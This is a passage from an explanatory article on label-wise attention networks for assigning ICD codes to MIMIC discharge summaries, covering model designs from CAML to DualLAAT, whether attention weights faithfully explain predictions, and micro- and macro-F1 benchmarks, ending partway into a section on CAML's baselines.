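# Label-wise attention for assigning ICD codes to clinical notes, and whether its weights explain the predictions

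## The coding task, the MIMIC records and what counts as an explanation

Label-wise attention is a component of neural networks that assign diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital notes. It weights the words of a note separately for each possible code, so a heart-failure code and a bone-fracture code can draw on different passages. Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, built a coding model around it and offered the most heavily weighted words as the explanation for each code. Most later work on explainable coding has done the same. Researchers disagree about whether those words explain the prediction, and the dispute is hard to follow without knowing what the codes are for, where the data come from and what counts as an explanation.

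### What hospital coders do

The codes come from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which gives each diagnosis an identifier. In the ninth version, ICD-9, the code 428.20 means "Systolic heart failure, unspecified". Companion lists cover procedures. US hospitals moved from ICD-9 to ICD-10 in 2015.

Gan, Rybinski and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning AI Research with the Needs of Clinical Coding Workflows*, describe how a US hospital stay is usually documented and coded. During the stay, staff add laboratory results, imaging reports and other documents to the patient's record. At discharge, the attending doctor writes a discharge summary, which recounts the whole stay. A clinical coder then reads the record and picks the ICD codes. The relevant codes determine a payment group with a set rate, and therefore much of what the hospital earns. Codes are also used for statistics.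 In Scotland, for example, they go into a national dataset that supports health planning and epidemiology.

According to *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (2026), a coder assigning US diagnosis codes looks up a term in an alphabetical index, checks the candidate code against a second, structured list, applies the conventions of the code's chapter, and keeps only codes for conditions that actively affected the patient's care. A summary can therefore mention a disease several times without being assigned its code.

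Dong, Falis and colleagues (2022) report in *Automated Clinical Coding* that a coder in Scotland handles about 60 cases a day, or seven to eight minutes each, yet backlogs can run to months or more than a year. They put average coding accuracy in the UK at around 83%, with individual studies ranging from 50% to 98%. Gan and colleagues report that in the US, coding errors and efforts to reduce them cost an estimated $25 billion a year, and that the authorities may treat some errors as fraud.

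Coding is difficult partly because of the text. Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024), in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, give a sample note about a 63-year-old woman "presenting from an OSH with septic shock found to have MSSA endocarditis". A coder has to know that OSH means an outside hospital and MSSA is a strain of *Staphylococcus aureus*, and then choose 421.0, "Acute and subacute bacterial endocarditis". The same sentence abbreviates her coronary disease and diabetes, which may need their own codes. A typical summary runs to around 1,500 words, and a few exceed 10,000. Coding is also difficult because there are so many codes, most of them rare. Mullenbach and colleagues count over 15,000 in ICD-9 and over 140,000 in the ICD-10 diagnosis and procedure lists together.

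### The MIMIC records

Public research on the task relies heavily on the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care (MIMIC), because no other dataset open to researchers is close to it in size. Gan and colleagues mention two other public sets, with 978 and 1,000 admissions.

*MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) introduces a dataset of patients treated in the critical care units of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2012, with all codes in ICD-9. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) covers everyone admitted to the same hospital's emergency department or an intensive care unit between 2008 and 2019. That period spans the change from ICD-9 to ICD-10, so some stays have codes from the older version and others from the newer one. The curators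 removed names, dates and other identifying details from both datasets, and anyone who wants access must complete a training course and sign an agreement.

Nguyen, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Mimic-IV-ICD*, matched the discharge summaries to their codes and compared the resulting collections:

| | MIMIC-III | MIMIC-IV, ICD-9 stays | MIMIC-IV, ICD-10 stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries with codes | 52,726 | 209,359 | 122,317 |
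| Average words per summary | 1,462 | 1,460 | 1,662 |
| Average codes per summary | 13.9 | 13.4 | 16.1 |
| Distinct codes | 8,922 | about 11,300 | 26,096 |

The exact counts differ slightly between research groups because each cleans the data differently. MIMIC has since added stays up to 2022, but coding research has largely kept to the older release. The experiment in *Beyond ICD Codes* (October 2026) still uses MIMIC-III and the 2008–2019 version of MIMIC-IV. The two sets come from the same hospital and overlap in time, so a result that holds on both has weaker support than one that holds at two hospitals.

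The codes in both sets are billing records. For MIMIC-IV, trained professionals assigned up to 39 diagnoses per stay after reading the signed notes. Researchers treat these codes as the right answers, but they are only roughly right. Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard*, point out that nobody had validated the MIMIC-III codes a second time, and estimate that the most frequent ones are under-coded by up to 35%. When a model predicts a code that the hospital did not bill, the model may be wrong or the coder may have missed something. Coders also work from the whole record, while most models use only the discharge summary. If the evidence for a code appears only in a radiology report, no highlight in the summary can show it.

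Researchers frame the task as multi-label classification, in which a model predicts whether each code on a fixed list applies and can assign any number of them. In the full setting, the list contains every code in the data, about 8,900 in MIMIC-III. In the top-50 setting, it contains only the 50 most frequent codes, and researchers drop any summary that has none of these.

The top-50 setting is far easier than predicting the full set of codes, and it leaves out most of the coding task. Gan and colleagues calculate that the 50 most common codes make up 33.92% of all code occurrences in MIMIC-III, and that no stay has all its codes among them. At the other extreme, half the ICD-10 codes in the benchmark that Nguyen and colleagues built appear on three summaries or fewer.

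### How a coding model learns

A neural network is a calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The 2018 model of Mullenbach and colleagues had about six million. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network first replaces each token with a list of numbers. A part of the network called the encoder then recalculates each list using the surrounding text, and the result is the token's hidden vector. The word "failure" therefore has different hidden vectors in "heart failure" and "renal failure".

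Label-wise attention then combines the hidden vectors into a separate summary for each code. The network computes a raw score, the logit, from each summary and converts it into a probability. If the probability passes a threshold, the model predicts the code. Many studies fix the threshold at 0.5 without justifying the choice, as Gan and colleagues complain, while others choose the value that works best on a held-back portion of the data. With a lower threshold, the model predicts more codes, including more wrong ones.

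The parameters start as random numbers, and the network learns useful values from examples. For each summary in the training data, a program compares the model's probabilities with the codes the hospital assigned and computes a penalty for each code. If the model gave a code probability *p*, the penalty is −ln *p* when the hospital assigned the code and −ln(1 − *p*) when it did not. For an assigned code, a probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.30. The program adds up the penalties for a batch of summaries, adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the total, and moves on to the next batch, many thousands of times. A code with only three examples gives the model very little to learn from. In MIMIC-III, according to Dong and colleagues, around 5,000 codes appear fewer than ten times in the training data.

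The model is not trained on which words justify a code, because the hospital assigned codes to the whole stay and kept no record of which sentence led to which code. Training reinforces any pattern that correlates with the code, such as the name of the disease, a drug that doctors often prescribe for it, or a stock phrase from one ward.

The random starting point, which programmers set with a number called the seed, also matters. Two copies of a network trained on the same data with different seeds end up with different parameters, even if they are about equally accurate, so careful studies repeat the training. Edin and colleagues trained each of their models with ten seeds.

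### Why coders want to see the text

Most proposals have a person check the model's codes, either a coder who accepts or rejects each suggestion or an auditor who reviews them afterwards. A list of codes alone doesn't help the reviewer much. Edin and colleagues point out that the reviewer must still find the evidence for each code in the documentation, and with some fifteen codes and a long note this takes up much of the time the model was meant to save. Dong and colleagues, who discussed the problem with coding experts in Scotland and elsewhere in the UK, list explainability among the main obstacles to adoption.

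Explanations of predicted codes usually highlight words in the note. Feature attribution methods score each token by its influence on a prediction, and in medical coding the scores are most often attention weights. In one published example from Mullenbach and colleagues, the predicted code is 934.1, "Foreign body in main bronchus". Their program printed the four-word stretch that the attention layer weighted most heavily, with five words on either side. The passage includes "bronchoscopy performed showing large mucus plug on the left", with "large mucus plug on" highlighted. The words "foreign body" do not appear in it, so a search for the code's title would not have led a reviewer there.

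A highlight like this can help the reviewer find the relevant passage, which only requires it to mark the right place. It can also serve as an explanation of why the model predicted the code, and so as a reason to trust or distrust the prediction. In that case, the highlighted words must be the ones that produced the prediction.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, supplied the terms researchers now use for this difference. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. An explanation can have either without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse them, and give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation.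 If the explanation is merely persuasive but the judge takes it for the model's reasoning, that may be worse than having no explanation.

The same thing could happen to a coder, as in this invented case. A confused elderly man arrives with a cough. The emergency doctor writes "concern for pneumonia" and starts two antibiotics, ceftriaxone and azithromycin. The chest X-ray is clear. The team finds a urinary tract infection, stops the azithromycin and continues the ceftriaxone. The model gives the ICD-9 code for pneumonia a probability of 0.91, and the screen highlights "concern for pneumonia". The coder, who has seven minutes for the case and a dozen other suggestions to check, sees that the doctor named the disease and accepts the code.

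Suppose that the word "pneumonia" had almost no effect on the model. Deleting it from the note lowers the probability only to 0.88, but deleting the two drug names lowers it to 0.12, because in the training data that pair of antibiotics usually went with a pneumonia code. The highlight was therefore plausible but unfaithful. If the screen had highlighted the drug names, the coder would probably have wondered what the antibiotics were for, which the note explained a few lines further down. Instead, the hospital bills for a disease the patient did not have, and a false case enters the statistics.

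A faithful explanation would not always have prevented the coder's mistake. If the model had relied on "concern for pneumonia" and missed the clear X-ray, an accurate highlight would have shown the same three words. A faithful explanation shows the evidence the model used, good or bad, and the coder still has to judge it. With an unfaithful explanation, the coder may be judging evidence the model never used. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025), a study of explanations in ICD coding, warns of over-trust and over-interpretation partly for this reason, and recommends evaluating explanations before building them into a product.

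The distinction also limits what can count as evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because if they already understood the model, they would not need the explanation. A physician who calls a highlight informative is judging its plausibility. Better performance by users doesn't show faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to reject predictions with highlighted punctuation, and their accuracy would rise. That might be useful to a hospital that only wants fewer coding errors, but the highlights would reveal nothing about how the model decides.

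*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that still uses the 2020 definitions, explains that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests of faithfulness. Each test makes its own assumptions, and the verdicts can differ between tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expected this, because any explanation simpler than the model loses information and so will fail on some input. They recommend asking how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs, rather than whether it is faithful. Earlier authors had treated attention as interpretable by design, but Jacovi and Goldberg reply that this claim, like any other, should be believed only after it has been tested.

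## How label-wise attention turns a discharge summary into codes

Mullenbach and colleagues designed their 2018 model, CAML (Convolutional Attention for Multi-Label classification), around the conjecture that the evidence for a code usually sits in a short stretch of text. That stretch could be anywhere in the summary, and different codes depend on different stretches, so CAML's encoder turns every short stretch into a hidden vector. Later models in this family have mostly replaced the encoder and changed the attention layer much less, so CAML's equations cover a large part of what they compute.

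### From words to hidden vectors

A program first cleans the note by lowercasing the text and deleting every token that contains no letter. It keeps "250mg" but deletes "500", so a sodium reading of 118 becomes just "sodium". The program then replaces words found in fewer than three training documents with one shared placeholder and cuts the note off after 2,500 tokens. Most summaries are shorter than that, but the model never receives the final pages of the longest ones.

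Each word then gets an embedding, a list of 100 numbers. Mullenbach and colleagues set the initial numbers by running word2vec over all the discharge summaries, which gives similar lists to words with similar surroundings. They then let training adjust the numbers.

The encoder is a convolution, a set of filters that slide along the text. A CAML filter covers ten consecutive words, so it has 10 × 100 = 1,000 weights and one added constant. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the 1,000 embedding numbers under the filter, adds up the products and the constant, and passes the total through a simple non-linear function g. CAML has 50 filters, and their 50 outputs at position n form the hidden vector hₙ:

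hₙ = g(W ∗ [xₙ, …, xₙ₊₉] + c)

Here xₙ is the embedding of the n-th word, W holds the filter weights and c holds the constants. The filters use the same weights throughout the note, so a ten-word phrase produces the same hidden vector in the first paragraph as in the last. Padding the ends of the note with zeros leaves one hidden vector per token. Each vector covers only a ten-word window, so two facts more than ten words apart never enter the same vector.

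### A separate weighting for each code

A note of 1,500 tokens is now 1,500 hidden vectors, and the network has to condense them before it can score a code. For this, CAML has a vector uₗ of 50 numbers for each code l. The network multiplies each entry of hₙ by the matching entry of uₗ and adds up the results. This sum, the dot product hₙ · uₗ, is the score of position n for code l. A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

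αₗₙ = exp(hₙ · uₗ) / Σₘ exp(hₘ · uₗ)

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the weights for one code sum to 1. The exponential also exaggerates differences: a position whose score is one point higher gets about 2.7 times the weight. The network then averages the hidden vectors with these weights, which gives the code its own summary of the note, and computes a probability from the summary:

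vₗ = Σₙ αₗₙ hₙ

pₗ = σ(βₗ · vₗ + bₗ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Each code also has its own vector βₗ and number bₗ. The quantity inside the brackets is the logit, which σ maps to a value between 0 and 1. The attention weights depend on uₗ, and βₗ sets how much each number in the resulting summary counts for or against the code.

Suppose a note has three positions and each hidden vector has two numbers instead of 50. The code has u = (1, 0), β = (1, 1) and b = −1.

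| Position | Hidden vector | Score | exp(score) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |

The exponentials add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The summary vector is 0.67 × (2, 0) + 0.09 × (0, 1) + 0.24 × (1, 1), or about (1.58, 0.33). The logit is 1.58 + 0.33 − 1 = 0.91, and the probability is 0.71. With a threshold of 0.5, the model predicts the code. A program that highlights the position with the largest weight would mark the first.

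Suppose a second code has the same β and b but u = (0, 1). Its scores are 0, 1 and 1, and its weights are about 0.16, 0.42 and 0.42. The summary is (0.73, 0.84) and the probability is 0.64. The same note therefore has a different summary for this code, and the highlights would fall on positions 2 and 3.

### What max-pooling does instead

Before 2018, a common way to condense the hidden vectors was max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each column. In the example, the largest first number is 2 and the largest second number is 1, so the summary is (2, 1). Every code receives the same summary, so codes can differ only in β and b. With β = (1, 1) and b = −1, the probability is 0.88.

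Mullenbach and colleagues trained a max-pooling network as a baseline and let an automatic search choose its settings. The search picked 500 filters, against 50 for CAML. That is what one would expect if a single summary has to hold the evidence for 8,922 codes at once, while each of CAML's summaries serves one code. As a result the baseline has more parameters, 9.86 million against 6.14 million, even though it has no attention layer. CAML's total breaks down as follows:

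| Part of CAML | Size | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 51,917 words × 100 | 5,191,700 |
| Convolution | 50 filters × 1,001 | 50,050 |
| Attention vectors uₗ | 8,922 codes × 50 | 446,100 |
| Output vectors βₗ and constants bₗ | 8,922 codes × 51 | 455,022 |

The attention layer makes up about 7% of the parameters. CAML was much more accurate than the max-pooling network at predicting all codes, but only about as accurate in the top-50 setting, where the 500 numbers are used to predict just 50 codes.

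### Training, and the problem of rare codes

CAML learns from the penalty described in the previous section, added up over all codes:

L = −Σₗ [yₗ ln pₗ + (1 − yₗ) ln(1 − pₗ)]

Here yₗ is 1 if the hospital assigned code l and 0 if it did not. In the worked example, the first code adds 0.34 to the total if the hospital assigned it and 1.25 if it did not. In the full setting, nearly all of the 8,922 terms are for codes that do not apply.

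This penalty also trains the attention vectors. Raising the weight of a position raises the logit if the position's value of β · hₙ is above the weighted average, β · v. In the example, the three values are 2, 1 and 2, and their weighted average is 1.91. Training therefore raises the weights of positions 1 and 3 and lowers that of position 2 if the hospital assigned the code, and does the opposite if it did not. Over thousands of notes, uₗ comes to give more weight to the kinds of text that helped the prediction.

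Each code has 101 parameters of its own (50 in uₗ, 50 in βₗ, and bₗ), and for a rare code a handful of notes must determine them all. Mullenbach and colleagues tried to fill the gap with the codes' official descriptions, in a variant they called Description Regularized CAML, or DR-CAML. A second small convolutional network, with max-pooling, turns the description of code l into a vector zₗ of 50 numbers. The training penalty then gains an extra term:

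(λ / m) Σ ‖zₗ − βₗ‖

The sum runs over the m codes that the hospital assigned to the note, ‖zₗ − βₗ‖ is the distance between the two vectors, and λ sets how strongly the penalty pulls them together. Codes with similar descriptions get similar z vectors, so their β vectors also become more similar, and a rare code can use what the model has learned about a common code with nearly the same name.

The design limits how much DR-CAML can learn from the code descriptions. The extra term acts on βₗ, while uₗ, which determines where the attention weight falls, is learned entirely from the training examples. The term also applies only to notes that have the code, so a description has no effect on a code with no training examples. The results also fit poorly with the aim of helping rare codes. In the full setting, which includes the rare codes, the best λ was only 0.01, and DR-CAML was slightly less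 accurate than CAML on most measures. It did better than CAML in the top-50 setting, with λ = 10. No code there is rare, but the training set is only a sixth of the size, so the descriptions may have helped simply by regularizing a model with little data.

### LAAT: a recurrent encoder and an extra projection

CAML's ten-word window does not suit every code. Vu, Nguyen and Nguyen (2020), in *A Label Attention Model for ICD Coding from Clinical Text*, give the example of V10.46, "Personal history of malignant neoplasm of prostate". In their sample note, "past medical history" is followed by a list that starts with asthma and high blood pressure, and "prostate cancer" appears much later. A coder needs both phrases, because a current cancer has a different code. Other researchers had already combined several window sizes in one encoder, but Vu and colleagues argued that it is hard to choose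 sizes that suit separate phrases of different lengths.

LAAT (for label attention) replaces CAML's convolution with a bidirectional LSTM. An LSTM is a recurrent network that processes the text one word at a time and updates its state as it goes, so its state at "prostate cancer" can still contain information from the heading many words earlier. One LSTM runs forward through the note and another runs backward, and each word's hidden vector joins their two states, giving 1,024 numbers per word in the full setting. LAAT also accepts 4,000 tokens, compared with 2,500 for CAML.

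The attention layer gains one step. If H is the table of all hidden vectors, with one column per word, LAAT computes

Z = tanh(WH)

A = softmax(UZ)

V = HAᵀ

The matrix W converts each hidden vector into a new vector, and tanh maps every entry to a value between −1 and 1. Each row of U belongs to one code and plays the same role as CAML's uₗ. The softmax is applied to each row of UZ, so the weights for each code sum to 1. LAAT uses these weights to average the original hidden vectors in H, and uses the converted vectors in Z only to compute the weights. It can therefore use some features of the text to locate a passage and others to decide whether the code applies.

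If W left the vectors of the worked example unchanged, tanh would turn the scores 2, 0 and 1 into 0.96, 0 and 0.76, and the weights would flatten to about 0.45, 0.17 and 0.37. The probability would fall only from 0.71 to 0.70. Training has to give U larger entries to concentrate the weight on one position.

Vu and colleagues adapted this layer from a 2017 method for classifying sentences, which computed several weightings of a text and merged them into one representation. They instead computed one weighting per code and kept a separate representation for each, because a discharge summary can require many codes.

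The extended model, JointLAAT, uses the structure of the ICD to help predict rare codes. Codes that share their first three characters belong to one category. For example, 322.0 ("Nonpyogenic meningitis"), 322.1 ("Eosinophilic meningitis") and 322.2 ("Chronic meningitis") all fall under 322 ("Meningitis of unspecified cause"). A category has at least as many examples as any code inside it. JointLAAT first predicts the categories and compresses those predictions into a vector of 128 numbers. It attaches this vector to the summary for each code before the final step, and training minimizes the penalties for categories and codes together. Part of the evidence for a code therefore comes through the category predictions, which have their own attention weights, so a highlight based only on the code's weights leaves that part out.

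### Weights for words and for sentences

*Explainable Automated Coding of Clinical Notes using Hierarchical Label-wise Attention Networks* (Dong, Suárez-Paniagua and colleagues, 2020) introduces HLAN, a model designed to identify the most important sentences as well as the most important words for each code, since a highlighted phrase can be hard to interpret without its surroundings. An earlier model, HA-GRU, weighted sentences separately for each code but weighted the words within a sentence the same way for all codes. HLAN weights both words and sentences separately for each code.

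HLAN cuts the note into 100 pieces of 25 tokens. A recurrent network runs over the words of each piece, and label-wise attention condenses the piece into one vector per code. For each code, a second recurrent network runs over the 100 piece vectors, and another attention layer, with its own vector for each code, weights the pieces and produces the summary. Dong and colleagues call the pieces sentences, but the pieces are fixed blocks that can start and stop anywhere. Splitting the text at real sentence boundaries lowered micro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that falls with every wrong or missed code, by up to 2.8 points. Dong and colleagues suspect that the model lost text when it forced sentences of different lengths into a fixed grid.

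They also replaced the random starting values of the code vectors with vectors from word2vec, which they ran over the lists of codes in the training data as if each patient's codes were a sentence. Codes that hospitals often assign together then start with similar vectors. Pneumonia (486) and acute respiratory failure (518.81) appear together on more than 1,500 MIMIC-III summaries but sit in different branches of the ICD, so neither the code hierarchy nor the descriptions would have linked them. The researchers used these vectors to initialize both the attention layers and the output layer, and the same method works for CAML.

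The added detail takes a lot of memory. In CAML, all codes share one set of hidden vectors. HLAN has a separate vector of 200 numbers for every combination of piece and code. With 8,921 codes, that comes to about 178 million numbers per note before the recurrent network over the pieces runs. Dong and colleagues ran out of memory and could not train HLAN on all codes.

*Hierarchical Label-wise Attention Transformer Model for Explainable ICD Coding* (Liu, Perez-Concha and colleagues, 2022) kept the two levels but changed the encoder to a transformer. A transformer recalculates each token's vector from all the other tokens in its input, through several layers. Developers usually pretrain such a model on large amounts of unlabeled text, so it has already learned much about language before it is trained to assign codes. Liu and colleagues started with XLNet, a general-purpose transformer, and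 pretrained it further on all 2.08 million clinical notes in MIMIC-III.

HiLAT divides a discharge summary into ten chunks of 510 tokens. It applies LAAT's attention layer within each chunk, then weights the ten resulting chunk representations for each code. Because the token weights sum to 1 inside every chunk, a token in an irrelevant chunk can still have a high weight. For highlighting, the program therefore multiplies each token's weight by the weight of its chunk. A token with weight 0.6 in a chunk with weight 0.1 scores 0.06, while a token with weight 0.2 in a chunk with weight 0.8 scores 0.16. Transformers often split a word into several tokens, so the program also adds up the scores of each word's tokens.

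Liu and colleagues noticed that the discharge diagnosis, which is dense with codable information, usually comes near the end of a summary, where truncation would remove it from long notes. They moved that section to the front, but this raised micro-F1 by only 0.1 points. They also tested the upper level of attention by replacing its chunk weights with simpler pooling. Micro-F1 fell by 8.9 points with a plain average but by only 0.7 with max-pooling. The model needed some way to favor the important chunks, and learned weights did this only slightly better than taking the maximum.

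All of those experiments used the top-50 setting. Duan, Jiang and Yu (2023) report in *MHLAT* that HiLAT needs too much memory to train on the full set of codes. Their model returns to a single level but applies label-wise attention twice. After the first pass, it updates the code vectors with the information each code's attention drew from the note, and the token vectors with information about the codes, then computes the weights again. In the top-50 setting, the second pass added only 0.2 points of micro-F1, and a third made the model worse.

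### PLM-ICD and PLM-CA: pretrained transformers on all codes

Pretrained transformers had outperformed older networks on most language tasks, and researchers expected them to do the same in medical coding, but this took several attempts. Ji, Hölttä and Marttinen (2021), in *Does the Magic of BERT Apply to Medical Code Assignment?*, combined label-wise attention with BERT, the best-known pretrained transformer, and tried versions pretrained on general, biomedical and clinical text. A carefully trained convolutional network still did better on the 50 most frequent codes.

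In *PLM-ICD* (2022), Huang, Tsai and Chen identified input length as one reason BERT-type models had underperformed on ICD coding. These models accept at most 512 tokens, but a MIMIC-III summary averages about 2,000 once its words are split into pieces. To test the effect of the missing text, the researchers cut LAAT's input from 4,000 words to 512, and its micro-F1 on all codes fell from 57.5 to 47.3.

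The number of codes is another difficulty. BERT classifiers usually use the vector of one special token at the start of the input as a summary of the whole text. Huang and colleagues applied this method to whole notes by averaging the special-token vectors of all segments. BERT scored 65.4 against LAAT's 71.5 on the top 50 codes, and 40.9 against 57.5 on the full set of almost 9,000. The two models have different encoders, so neither gap alone proves that the shared summary caused BERT's lower score, but the gap nearly tripled with the larger set of codes, as one would expect if a single summary were the bottleneck. The researchers also blamed the difference in language between clinical notes and the books and Wikipedia articles BERT learned from.

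Their model, PLM-ICD, addresses each problem. It starts from a transformer pretrained on biomedical or clinical text. It cuts the note into segments short enough for the transformer, encodes each one separately, and joins the hidden vectors back into one table H. Then it applies LAAT's attention layer to the whole table, followed by one output vector per code. PLM-ICD uses a single softmax over the entire note, so the weights of any two tokens are directly comparable, whereas HiLAT normalizes the weights inside each chunk and again across chunks. However, PLM-ICD's encoder gives each token context only from its own segment. If "past medical history" and "prostate cancer" fall into different segments, only the attention layer can combine them.

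PLM-ICD became a standard model for research on explaining ICD code predictions. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025) uses PLM-ICD, CAML and LAAT as the attention-based models in its comparison.

Edin and colleagues chose PLM-ICD for their study of explanations in 2024, but found that it occasionally crashed during training. They traced the trouble to numerical overflow in the attention and output layers, which means that some values grew too large for the computer to represent. They replaced the label-wise layer with cross-attention, the standard mechanism by which one part of a transformer draws on another, and called the result PLM-CA:

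K = HWₖ and V = HWᵥ

Aⱼ = softmax(CⱼKᵀ)

pⱼ = σ(layernorm(AⱼV) · w)

Here each row of H is one token's hidden vector, and Cⱼ is the vector of code j. The matrix Wₖ converts the hidden vectors into the form that the network compares with Cⱼ, and Wᵥ converts them into the form that it averages. Layernorm rescales the average to a standard size, which helps keep the numbers in range. The change removed the instability and raised micro-F1 on all codes from 59.5 to 60.0. The encoder is still a transformer pretrained on medical articles and clinical notes. PLM-ICD has 131 million parameters, more than twenty times as many as CAML.

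PLM-CA also differs from its predecessors in using the same output vector w for all codes. CAML, LAAT and PLM-ICD each have a separate output vector for every code, so two codes could have identical weights on a note and still get different probabilities. In PLM-CA, Cⱼ enters the calculation only through the weights, so two codes with identical weights on a note must get identical probabilities.

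### The cost of one pattern per code

All of these models compute a weight for every pair of token and code. For CAML, with 2,500 tokens and 8,922 codes, that is about 22 million weights per note, nearly all of them for codes that do not apply. In *A Pseudo Label-wise Attention Network for Automatic ICD Coding*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2021) worked out the computation and memory needed for 2,500 tokens, 10,000 codes and hidden vectors of 128 numbers. Averaging the vectors for every code takes 128 × 2,500 × 10,000 = 3.2 billion multiplications, and the computer has to store 25 million weights.

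They considered much of this redundant, because closely related codes should depend on mostly the same passages. Their model therefore learns a small number of weightings that all codes share, 256 for the full MIMIC-III set. Each weighting produces a summary of the note. To score a code, the network compares the code's vector with every summary, turns the comparisons into proportions with another softmax, and mixes the summaries in those proportions. The code's vector comes from a pretrained transformer that processes the code and its title as text, so the model can also score codes that never occurred in training. With 128 weightings, the calculation above shrinks to 204.8 million multiplications and 1.6 million stored numbers, each about a sixteenth of the earlier figure.

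Wu and colleagues measured the memory saving by training two versions of their model on all the MIMIC-III codes, in batches of 128 notes. The version with shared weightings needed 24.2 GB of graphics memory, compared with 84.4 GB for the version with one weighting per code. The shared version was also more accurate, with a micro-F1 about 8% higher in relative terms. On a private set of Chinese hospital records with 1,177 codes, 8 weightings performed clearly worse than 48, but adding more beyond a certain number did not improve the results.

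Sharing weightings among codes makes predictions harder to explain, however, because no code has weights of its own to read off. A program would have to combine the shared weightings in the code's proportions. The combined weights would only approximate the calculation, because the summary each weighting produces passes through a non-linear step before the summaries are mixed.

### Recent designs that keep the layer

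New models still use label-wise attention. *Deep Label-Wise Attentive Temporal Convolutional Networks Improve Medical Coding* (2026) places CAML's attention mechanism on top of a deeper convolutional encoder. Each layer roughly doubles the stretch of text that a hidden vector covers, which addresses the same narrow window that led Vu and colleagues to use recurrent networks. *Structured Information Matters* (2025) describes a model that combines the note with a graph of medical facts about the patient. Its attention layer computes several sets of weights per code and can assign weight to both words and graph nodes.

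Liu and Nguyen (2026), in *Bridging the Version Gap*, changed the code side of the layer. Nguyen had also worked on LAAT and HiLAT. In all the models from CAML to PLM-CA, the code vectors are parameters that training sets one by one, so a model trained on ICD-9 has no vector for an ICD-10 code. Hospitals lose years of coded records this way each time the system changes, and only 24.3% of ICD-9 diagnosis codes have an exact match in ICD-10. The new model, DualLAAT, has a second encoder that computes the vector of a code from its written description:

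A = softmax(tanh(CW₁) · tanh(W₂H))

Here C holds the description vectors, one row per code, and W₁ and W₂ map codes and text into a common space. The rest follows LAAT, with several weightings per code. In DR-CAML, a description could only influence a code's output vector, but here it determines how the code's attention is distributed over the text. A code with no training examples still gets a weighting, and a single model can handle both ICD-9 and ICD-10.

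To reduce computation during training, DualLAAT scores only a sample of the codes. For each batch of 32 notes, it takes the codes that occur in the batch and adds randomly chosen absent ones until it has 8,192. DualLAAT has 37 million parameters and covers three datasets, whereas PLM-ICD would need three separate models with 402 million parameters in total.

Liu and Nguyen tested whether adding the ICD-9 records to the training data improves predictions for the roughly 18,000 ICD-10 codes that appear fewer than ten times in MIMIC-IV. Micro-F1 on these codes rose from 8.4 to 10.7, a relative gain of 27%, but a model at this level still misses or wrongly assigns most rare codes.

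## Benchmark scores with all codes and with the 50 most frequent codes

A coding model can make two kinds of mistake on a summary. It can predict a code that the hospital did not assign, which is a false positive (FP), or miss one that the hospital did assign, a false negative (FN). A correct prediction is a true positive (TP). Precision is the share of predicted codes that the hospital assigned, and recall is the share of assigned codes that the model predicted. F1 combines the two:

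F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Some papers print F1 as a fraction and others as a percentage, so 0.539 and 53.9 are the same score.

Suppose a test set has ten summaries and the model chooses among three codes. Eight patients have hypertension, four have heart failure, and one has a foreign body in the bronchus.

| Code | TP | FP | FN | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 7 | 1 | 1 | 87.5 |
| Heart failure | 3 | 1 | 1 | 75.0 |
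| Foreign body in bronchus | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All codes pooled | 10 | 2 | 3 | 80.0 |

Micro-F1, calculated from the pooled counts, is 80.0. Macro-F1, the average of the three separate scores, is 54.2. If the model had caught the single foreign-body case, micro-F1 would have been 84.6 and macro-F1 87.5, so one rare case can change macro-F1 a lot.

Macro-F1 also depends on which codes are averaged. If the example had a fourth code that none of the ten patients has and that the model never predicts, its F1 would be zero divided by zero. If the program records that as 0, macro-F1 drops from 54.2 to 40.6, although the model has made no additional mistakes.

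Precision@k needs no threshold. The program ranks the codes for each summary by probability, and precision@k is the share of the top k codes that the hospital assigned, averaged over all summaries. If the hospital assigned six of the top eight codes, precision@8 for that summary is 75%. Mullenbach and colleagues considered precision@8 the most informative score because they imagined a coder reviewing a fixed number of suggestions.

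They also calculated that a system that was perfect on the 500 most common MIMIC-III codes and ignored all the others would have a micro-F1 of 84.2 and a macro-F1 of 5.2. Since its precision would be perfect, its recall would be about 73%, so fewer than 6% of the codes account for nearly three quarters of the hospital's code assignments. A system can therefore have a high micro-F1 while failing completely on most codes.

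### CAML against its baselines

For the full setting, Mullenbach and colleagues used 47,724 summaries for training, 1,632 for choosing settings and 3,372 for testing. They divided the data by patient, so nobody has one stay in the training set and another in the test set. The training summaries have 15.9 codes each on average. (The lower MIMIC-III average of 13.9 in the overview by Nguyen and colleagues appears to count three-character categories. Their count of full codes in the training summaries is 15.7.)

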